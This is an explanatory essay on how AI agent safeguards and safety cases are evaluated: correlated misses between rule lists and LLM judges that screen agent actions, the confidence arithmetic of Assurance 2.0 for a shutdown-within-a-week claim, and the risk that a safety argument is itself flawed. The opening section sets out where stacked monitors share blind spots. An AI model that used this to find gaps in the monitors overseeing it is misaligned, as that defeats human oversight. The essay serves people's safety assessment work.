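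Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, directly measured joint failures of safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. One safeguard was a list of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
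|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The number of actions that both judges missed was nearly five times what it would be if their errors were independent, while the number missed by both the rules and a judge was very close to what independence predicts. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Similarly, language models that check one another's answers often share errors even when they come from different companies.

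Yang doesn't conclude that the rules and the judges are independent. The 1.3% represents only seven actions, and a planned statistical test failed to establish independence. On another team's data, where every safeguard missed most of the dangerous actions, pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The rules also missed 53% of the actions in an area they weren't written for, so a safeguard can have different weaknesses from the others and still perform badly.

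The experiment had no adversary adapting to get past the safeguards, so it did not test OscarD's objection about adversaries. Yang summarises an earlier study that included an adaptive adversary and examined several safeguards built around a single model. All 15 measurable pairs of safeguards tended to fail together.

Yang's five safeguards worked better together than any one did alone, but far less well than they would have if their failures were independent. If a request for human review counts as a catch, all five missed the same two of 560 dangerous actions, or about 0.4%. The best single safeguard missed 1.4%, about four times as many. Multiplying the five separate miss rates predicts one miss in about 280,000, so the actual rate was roughly a thousand times higher than predicted. With only two misses, that ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 3,600.

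Improving one layer didn't necessarily improve the stack. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule list's own miss rate fell by about a fifth, but the rules combined with any three judges caught nothing new, because the judges had already caught those actions. Yang recommends choosing safeguards that work in different ways and testing them together, because a safeguard's accuracy on its own doesn't show how much it adds to the stack.

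## Putting a confidence figure on a safety case

Joint tests like Yang's measure how often a stack of safeguards fails on known kinds of attack. A developer who wants to release a system also has to argue that those were the right tests, that no serious danger was overlooked, and that staff will act on a warning. A safety case sets out this whole argument and its evidence in a structured form. Its conclusion is usually unqualified, for example that releasing the system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, but whoever approves the release needs to know how far to trust it.

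*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to express confidence in a safety case as a probability. It uses Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for systems such as aircraft controls. A case in this method is a tree of claims. The conclusion at the top rests on more specific claims, and the lowest claims rest on evidence such as test results. A step in the argument can also have a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the step to be valid. For example, a side-claim might be that a test resembled real use.

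A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. A claim may be false, the evidence for it may be unreliable, or the evidence may be sound but not support the claim. Reviewers search for defeaters, and the developer has to refute each one, change the system or the argument, or accept the remaining doubt as too small to matter.

### Seven conditions for a shutdown within a week

Barrett and colleagues expanded a published template for arguing that an AI system can't cause serious harm through hacking. In one branch, the developer claims it would notice a new type of cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. This allows one day to detect the attack through monitoring, five for staff to revise the safety case, and one to shut the system down. Barrett and colleagues invented their percentages for illustration.

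| Condition | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Shutdown within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| No delay between the stages | | 80% | 80% |

Multiplying all seven percentages gives 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. A second method, the sum of doubts, adds up the seven doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. The doubts here add up to 150%, so this method gives zero confidence.

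Only multiplication assumes independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that both methods do. Summing the doubts gives a lower bound on the joint probability whether or not the claims are independent, and the upper bound is the lowest of the seven figures, 60%. The 17% could therefore be far too high or far too low.

The range is much narrower when confidence in each claim is high. If each of four claims has a confidence of 95%, the confidence that all four hold is between 80% and 95%. Assuming independence gives 81.5%, which is close to the most cautious figure, so a developer whose claims tend to be true together will understate the confidence by assuming it.

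To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, however, each of the seven figures must be about 99.3% by either method, which Barrett and colleagues expect to be extremely difficult. That claim is only a fragment of a safety case. With 100 conditions, each would need 99.95% to reach the same 95%.

Both methods also give vaguer arguments higher scores. A developer who justifies a step with one claim at 90% scores better than one who spells out three necessary conditions at 95% each, which multiply to 86%. To correct for this, Bloomfield and Rushby let the assessor raise the result by hand, so the final figure depends partly on the assessor's personal judgment.

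Another branch of the same example assumes stationarity and a thin tail. Its claim that a new AI-assisted attack won't cost more than $1 billion in seven days is based on no new type of attack having done so before. If the record contained 20 such attacks, all below $1 billion, the chance that the next one exceeds that amount could still be as high as 14% by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule. That limit assumes that attacks with AI resemble earlier ones without it, and it doesn't restrict how far above $1 billion a loss might go.

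### Doubts that depend on one another

Barrett and colleagues list two defeaters, or reasons to doubt the seven-day claim: some past attacks went unnoticed for weeks, and managers under pressure might refuse to shut the system down. They give the first a 75% chance of being correct and the second 65%. Refuting the first would raise confidence in the claim from 17% to 25%, and refuting the second would raise it to 20%.

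Barrett and colleagues decide which defeater to investigate first by adding each one's probability to the gain in confidence from refuting it, then dividing the sum by the effort required. With equal weights, the first defeater scores 1.38 and the second 0.85. The gain hardly affects this ranking because it is much smaller than the probability. They advise teams to check how sensitive the scores are to the weights.

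The ranking treats the defeaters as independent, and they acknowledge four ways in which that can fail:

- One defeater may be more likely to hold if another does.
- One test may settle two defeaters, so that the second takes no extra effort.
- Fixing one problem may change the system so much that another defeater no longer applies.
- Several defeaters may form a group that makes sense only as a whole.

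The first kind of dependence affects the probability that the argument survives. The chance that neither defeater holds is about 9% if the two are independent, but it could be anywhere from zero to 25% depending on how they are related. A company that neglects its monitoring may also be more likely to resist shutdowns. The two problems would then tend to be present or absent together, which would raise the figure above 9%. Dependence in effort can reverse the order of work, since one demanding test that settles five doubts may be more worthwhile than five easy tests. Barrett and colleagues leave a method for handling these dependencies to future research.

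### The same three figures, from 55% to 99.7%

In December 2025, the designers of Assurance 2.0 withdrew their general recommendation of both methods. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that the right formula depends on why a claim has several supporting claims. Its example uses three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
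|---|---|
| All must hold, dependence unknown (lower bound) | 55% |
| All must hold, independent | 61% |
| All must hold, each more likely given the earlier ones | 76% |
| Each covers a separate third of the possible situations | 85% |
| Each covers a share of 50%, 30% or 20% | 86.5% |
| Any one is enough, but they share all their weaknesses | 90% |
| Any one is enough, and their flaws are independent | 99.7% |

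With the same three inputs, the doubt about the conclusion ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150, depending on how the assessor combines them. An assessor who reports only the inputs and the result leaves out the decision that most affected the result.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with two hazards, where 60% of the risk comes from the first alone, 30% from the second alone and 10% from everything else. Weighting confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% by these shares gives an average of 90.5%. This average is correct if exactly one of the three situations will arise and the shares are their probabilities. If the system must withstand all three during its life, confidence that it will do so can't exceed 80%, and is 68% if the outcomes are independent.

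They also reworked the shutdown example and concluded that multiplication is exactly right for it, because each stage is defined as following the one before. They got 21.8%, which becomes 17% again once the 80% for no delays is included.

Multiplying the confidence figures is correct only if the experts judged each claim assuming the earlier ones were true. The second claim is worded as conditional only on someone having detected an attack, but the product rule requires confidence in that claim given that monitoring catches every new attack within a day. Monitoring that good would be evidence of a competent and well-funded team, and Barrett and colleagues note that the same people and budget may serve all three stages. Experts who ignored this would have given figures that are too low for the later stages.

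### Two arguments for one conclusion

A developer may have two separate arguments for a claim, either of which would be enough. Suppose each leaves a 10% doubt. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is 1%. If they share a flaw that accounts for all the doubt, the chance is 10% and the second argument adds nothing. Assuming independence is optimistic here and can understate the doubt tenfold.

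In *Multi-Legged Arguments*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003) studied how diversity between the arguments in a multi-legged argument affects confidence. In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) compared this approach to N-version programming, with arguments in place of programs. They examined an idealised two-argument case using a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how quantities influence one another, with a table of conditional probabilities for each quantity.

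Bloomfield and Rushby adapted part of that work into an example with made-up numbers about testing software. The specification, which describes what the software should do, has a 99% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the software has a 99% chance of being correct and the answer key for the tests has a 95% chance. If the specification is wrong, those chances fall to 50% and 2%.

Overall, the software has a 1.5% chance of being wrong and the answer key has a 5.9% chance. If the two errors were independent, the chance of both would be 0.09%, but the tables imply 0.54%, six times as much. A mistaken specification can cause errors in both the software and the test meant to catch them.

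A favorable result from a second argument can even lower confidence. Suppose a specification has a 90% chance of being right. The software is certainly safe if the specification is right and has a 50% chance of being safe if it is wrong, so confidence in the software is 95%. The software then passes a test based on the same specification. If the test would raise a false alarm 40% of the time with a right specification but never report a fault with a wrong one, passing is evidence that the specification is wrong. Confidence in the software falls to 92%.

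An assessor can also be too harsh about dependence. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%, which combine to 99.5% if they are independent. The assessor is only 90% sure that they are, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by 0.9 and get 89.5%. This is less than testing gives alone. If the 90% refers only to independence, the worst alternative is complete overlap, which still leaves 95%. The correct figure is then at least

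0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%

so their calculation makes the doubt about 11 times too large.

### A flaw in the argument itself

An argument can also fail in a way that no one has listed as a defeater. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is a conditional probability, namely the chance of disaster given that the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

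P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety case puts the risk at one in a million, but its argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 10 in a million (0.1% × 1%) to a total risk of about 11 in a million, which is more than nine-tenths of it.

Ord and colleagues use retraction rates as evidence of how often arguments are flawed. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This range is a rough guide, because many flawed papers are never retracted and safety arguments for dangerous technology usually get more checking than an average paper.

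Their example from physics is closer. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, put the risk of one kind of catastrophe below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be here to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected limit was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the risk was understated.

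For very low estimates, though, the correction almost always raises the risk, because nearly any value of P(X | not A) is higher than one in a million. It hardly changes large estimates. For example, a 0.1% chance of a flaw can move a 5% estimate, such as Carlsmith's original one, by at most 0.1 percentage points.

A second argument reduces the doubt if its flaws are independent of the first one's. The physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) gave three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous one fails. As with layered safeguards, the combined doubt can't fall below the chance of a flaw common to all the arguments.

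### When the inputs are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows the chance that an argument is flawed, or the risk if it is. The next table shows the total risk per million for different guesses at both, with the calculated risk kept at one in a million.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | 0.01% risk if flawed | 1% risk if flawed | 10% risk if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.01 | 2 | 11 |
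| 0.1% | 1.1 | 11 | 101 |
| 1% | 2 | 101 | about 1,000 |

The total varies by a factor of about 1,000, and an analyst could defend most of the entries in the table, so the formula is a weak way to produce a number.

Counting the risk that the safety argument is flawed is more useful as a test of someone else's number. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. For that to be the total risk, the part that comes from a possible flaw in the argument would also have to be below 10^−40, which no argument by fallible people could establish.

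Ord and colleagues apply the same test to the LHC with milder numbers. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument. A critic could reply that they had no substantive argument for a higher value either, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof.

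They admit that their own reasoning may be flawed too. If there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise a risk from one in a billion to one in a million, the combined estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original. This supports raising the estimate but still assumes that the one-in-a-million figure is correct.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain part of safety cases, since much of the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. A developer can accept both points without publishing a single figure as if it had been measured.

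### The confidence that critical systems need

Aviation has a much stricter standard than any figure in Barrett and colleagues' example. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain that a catastrophic failure should not occur in the entire life of all aircraft of one type, which means at most about one such failure per billion hours of flight. Without other information, a system that has run for n hours without failing has about an even chance of surviving another n. Testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years.

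Aircraft makers rely on prior confidence instead. If careful design and review make engineers 95% sure that the software has no critical faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Regulators also don't need assurance for the whole fleet's lifetime on the first day, because experience with the first few aircraft supports extending the assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that about 10,000 hours of testing might then be enough.

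The safety claim and the confidence in it are separate judgements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, interpret 95% confidence as expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. Suppose an engineer is 95% confident that a system fails once in a billion hours, and it fails once in a million hours if the engineer is wrong. The formula used for flawed arguments gives an overall rate of about 51 failures per billion hours, roughly 50 times the claimed rate. Claiming a lower failure rate with the same confidence would barely reduce the overall rate.

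AI developers have trouble obtaining the prior confidence because nobody understands how a large trained model works in as much detail as engineers understand flight software. Bloomfield and Rushby write that random tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour "deliver very low confidence". They recommend adding separate, well-understood guards or differently built systems, but warn against simply assuming that these components fail independently.

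None of the company or government AI safety frameworks examined in a late 2024 paper mentioned diverse components or defence in depth. Developers have since adopted layered safeguards, as Bengio's 2025 update reported, so a safety case that relies on those layers now has to justify any independence it claims between them.

### The case for leaving out the number

Many people who work with safety cases would rather not quantify confidence. Of the 19 people interviewed for Barrett and colleagues' *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), one had a positive view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion, and 13 had negative views. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative evidence to a single number, and others doubted that the results would be trustworthy.

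Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case and found implausible results. With one method, raising confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 0.01% to 99.9% raised confidence in the system's safety only from 86.4% to 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors using their own method would reject the weak case before calculating anything, because they first check that every claim is well enough supported to be accepted as true. This is a fair answer to extreme examples, but it relies mostly on the preliminary check, which isn't quantified.

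Barrett and colleagues tried to make the inputs more reproducible by using language models as the experts. Experts simulated by a single model share its blind spots, as do the simulated specialists in the cyberattack models.

Assurance 2.0's main standard is qualitative and requires a case to be so well supported that its assessors are confident no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. Another approach is to count defeaters, which are specific doubts about the case, so that 7|8 means a developer has resolved seven out of eight. This is not a probability of 87.5%, because the unresolved doubt may be serious enough to change the decision.

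Confidence stated in words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed partly because people involved in the American planning understood "fair chance" differently. They also cite the *Challenger* disaster, where engineers had serious concerns about cold seals but managers relied on unjustifiably precise risk estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby now treat numbers as a supplement, useful mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak points.

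*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes keeping the useful calculations without an overall score. An assessor estimates the chance of a failure, the chance that it causes harm given the safeguards, and the expected size of that harm, each conditional on what came before. The assessor must also disclose shared causes and heavy tails, and keep harms without a measurable size separate. Srivastava has not tested whether this leads to better decisions.

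For the seven-day shutdown, an assessor following that advice could report that detection is the weakest stage and that the same team may be responsible for all three stages. If the assessor also wanted to give a number, they could add the range of zero to 60%, which makes it much clearer than 17% does that the evidence can't support a release.
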